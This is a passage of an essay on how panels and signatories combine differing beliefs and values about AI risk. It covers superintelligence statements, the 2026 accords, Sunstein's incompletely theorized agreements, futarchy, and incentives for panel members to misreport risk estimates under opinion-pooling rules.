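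These reasons differ, but most of them don't conflict. If Gordon-Levitt came to share Bengio's fears, he would have one more reason to sign. Mongin's argument applies to people who would change sides if they accepted each other's beliefs, as in the story of the bridge. The published reasons contain no clear case of this. But one person could support the prohibition because they think superintelligence is close and would be disastrous, and another because they think it is so far off that the prohibition would do no harm. If the second person wants superintelligence as soon as it is possible, they would probably withdraw their support on learning that it was close.

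A bigger difficulty is that signers understood the proposal differently. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A signer writing in Asia Times called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The two may have had different options in mind, in which case the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't apply.

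The institute's poll shows how a similar agreement could break down. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of American adults think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it once developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. Together, these 64% oppose building it now, but if developers did show that it was safe and controllable, the 34% would allow it while the 30% would still oppose it.

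Signing a statement is also different from preferring what it proposes. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares signed although he would have written something different. Thezvi says his own purpose was to create common knowledge that many people object to superintelligence. People may also decline to sign a statement they welcome. In 2023 thezvi declined to sign a letter calling for a pause but was glad at first that it existed. A signature shows only that someone preferred signing to not signing, after considering how signing would look and what it might lead to.

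The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, looks much more like the bridge. The one-page accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside evaluators and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it remains voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

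Amodei's company has asked for a law requiring tests of advanced models, with power to block unsafe ones. If Amodei signed the accord because it would lead to such a law, and others support it because it makes one unnecessary, then at least one side is wrong about what the accord will do. Neither side has published enough to establish these motives. But observers should not take broad support for the accord as evidence that the companies can police themselves, because one signer may have supported it on the opposite assumption. The four layers, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes them, also concern whether safeguards work. They don't set a limit on acceptable risk, which is what A and B's values differ on.

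The Paris Call of November 2026 brought governments and companies together. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the shared aim as AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". A government mainly worried about safety and a company that mainly wants customers can both sign that sentence. The text's opening doesn't indicate which aim should take priority if they conflict. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* describes more specific goals, including independent public assessments and faster alerts about serious incidents.

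Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but that the French group CeSIA complained it is too weak. If CeSIA is right, signing committed the companies to little, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much risk they would accept or how much speed they would give up.

### The case for leaving reasons out

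The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would see much of this as a strength. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he points out that judges who disagree about fundamental principles often agree on how to decide a case, and can justify the decision on narrow grounds. This lets people with different convictions live under the same law. It also avoids telling the losing side that its deepest beliefs are wrong, and leaves room for the law to change. Sunstein doesn't claim such agreements are always just.

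Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended the same approach for AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They worried that researchers concerned with AI's near-term harms and those concerned with its long-term risks were failing to cooperate. They proposed that the two camps work together on policies both find useful, while keeping their separate reasons for supporting them.

This argument is serious because people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, or how much future generations matter, won't settle these questions before governments have to act. If they had to agree on reasons first, one holdout could block any decision. When the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that any workable version of the Statement on Superintelligence "would not feel nice to sign", the writer Scott Alexander replied that a group can first establish that people care and then work out a plan. Max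 Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, added that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

Adding details to a proposal can lose supporters as well as gain them. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever. He objected to the condition about safety because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised because he had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

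Sunstein and Mongin mostly answer different questions. Sunstein explains how people can act together and accept the result, while Mongin argues that their agreement doesn't show that the result is good. A group can accept both views, and the policies Stix and Maas have in mind rarely force it to choose between them. For example, outside testing of AI models is useful both to people worried about discrimination and to people worried about a takeover. If either worry turned out to be unfounded, the other would still justify the tests.

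Launching a dangerous system is different, because A would oppose it if A accepted B's estimate of the risk, and B would oppose it if B accepted A's utility for catastrophe. The panel can safely ignore members' reasons only if each member would still support the option after accepting the others' beliefs, or if a mistake would be easy to undo.

An organiser could find this out without a shared theory by asking each signer what would make them withdraw. A would answer "a risk above 2%", and the panel would see that B's estimate is far above that. For a statement like the one on superintelligence, the organiser could ask whether signers would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed that it was safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that supporters of a later declaration of AI policy priorities include Bannon and Bernie Sanders, and that these new allies don't necessarily share the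 safety movement's most extreme fears. Publishing such answers might lose the organisers some signatures, but lawmakers would have a better idea of what the remaining ones meant.

### Deliberation, experts and markets

The most obvious way to deal with conflicting beliefs is to discuss them before aggregating them. In *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion* (2006), the philosopher Richard Bradley argues that other people's opinions are evidence, since they may reflect information or skills one lacks. A rational person who hears others' opinions will therefore often revise their own. This makes an aggregation problem unstable, because the opinions to be combined change once the group's members learn what the others think.

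A and B might no longer agree after this. If A raised the risk estimate from 1% to 3% after hearing B's 30%, launching would be worth 0.97 − 1.50 = −0.53 to A, who would now want to hold. The panel would no longer be unanimous, but it would learn that its agreement had depended on A's confidence in an estimate that one conversation could change. Members may also defer to whoever is senior or most certain during discussion, so they should write down their estimates and evidence before anyone speaks.

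A government could instead have experts report the probabilities and an elected body decide how much risk to accept. This gives the people who would bear the risk some influence over the values, and it stops engineers from presenting their own tolerance for risk as a finding. As the theorem implies, voters who believe other probabilities may still all prefer an option that this procedure rejects. Overriding them seems fairer here than in a private venture, provided that the experts do know more.

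The division works only if the elected body also asks the experts for the probabilities of cures, wars and pandemics, because its limit should depend on what AI would achieve and on what could happen without it. Both bodies need the same definition of catastrophe. They should also fix the limit and the pooling rule before the estimates come in. Otherwise, someone who knows that a panel's forecasts average 10.1% by one method and 1.7% by another could pick the method that gives the decision they want.

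The economist Robin Hanson proposed a bolder version called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets estimate whether a proposed policy would raise it. Traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts the policy and on what it will be if the government doesn't, and the market cancels the bets whose condition isn't met. The policy becomes law if market prices clearly imply that it would raise welfare.

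Such a market is a pooling rule. If all the traders bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the price is an average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. Traders who predict well become richer, so their probabilities count for more. The market then works like a linear pool with the changing weights that Raiffa proposed.

This fails when the bet is on human extinction. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the system, once launched, turns out to be controllable. B thinks it is worth $70, so B should be willing to sell it for $99. But B profits from the sale only if everyone dies. Optimists will buy the contract and pessimists have no reason to sell it, so the price will approach $100 and the launch will look safe whatever the pessimists believe. Traders could bet on smaller disasters instead, since they would survive to collect. But someone would still have to judge how much a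 small disaster reveals about a large one, which is what people disagree about most.

### Incentives to misreport

Any method that combines numbers gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A honestly reports a risk of 1%, while B believes the risk is 30% and wants the panel to adopt that figure. B can achieve this by reporting 59% under linear pooling or about 95% under geometric pooling. Under geometric pooling, however, A can then bring the result back to 1% by reporting a risk of about 1 in 180,000, and the two can keep exaggerating without limit. If A reports 0% and B reports 100%, the geometric formula gives both outcomes a probability of zero and produces no answer. Linear pooling at least limits what one person can do, because once B has reported 59%, A cannot bring the average below 29.5%.

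Feys (2026), in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, proved that other formulas share this weakness. The paper is mainly about the pricing rules of cryptocurrency exchanges, but its mathematics also applies to opinion pooling. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can bring the group's probabilities closer to their own by misreporting, where closeness depends on the ratios between probabilities. With three or more possible worlds, a rule that has the best features of geometric pooling (it satisfies external Bayesianity, treats members alike and responds smoothly to their opinions) cannot be strategy-proof, except in degenerate cases.

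With only two worlds, the impossibility disappears. If C, who puts the risk at 2%, joins A and B, the panel can use the median, which is 2%. B can't raise it by claiming 95%. The median also satisfies external Bayesianity here, because shared evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the same person stays in the middle. With more worlds, the medians may not add up to 100%. A panel worried about manipulation therefore has some reason to ask a single yes-or-no question, although it would lose the detail that helps separate beliefs from values.

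Feys assumes that people want the group to share their opinion. A and B may care more about the decision, which can give them a reason to move the group's opinion away from their own. On the original scale, the panel holds because the honest average of 15.5% is above its 3.7% limit. If B reports 6% instead of 30%, the average falls to 3.5% and the panel launches. B therefore has a reason to understate the danger, even though B thinks it is greater than A does, and A has no reason to object. Reporting false utilities can also produce a launch. If A claims to value catastrophe at −5, the panel's limit rises to 22% and it launches even when both members report their probabilities honestly.

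So a panel can't count on overruling its members' unanimous preference if those members also supply its numbers. The people who estimate the risk should have no stake in the launch, which would exclude most employees of the company that built the system. Rewards for accuracy would help on questions that resolve soon, but not on extinction, where the panel's best protection is to require evidence with every estimate. B would then have to explain where the 6% came from.
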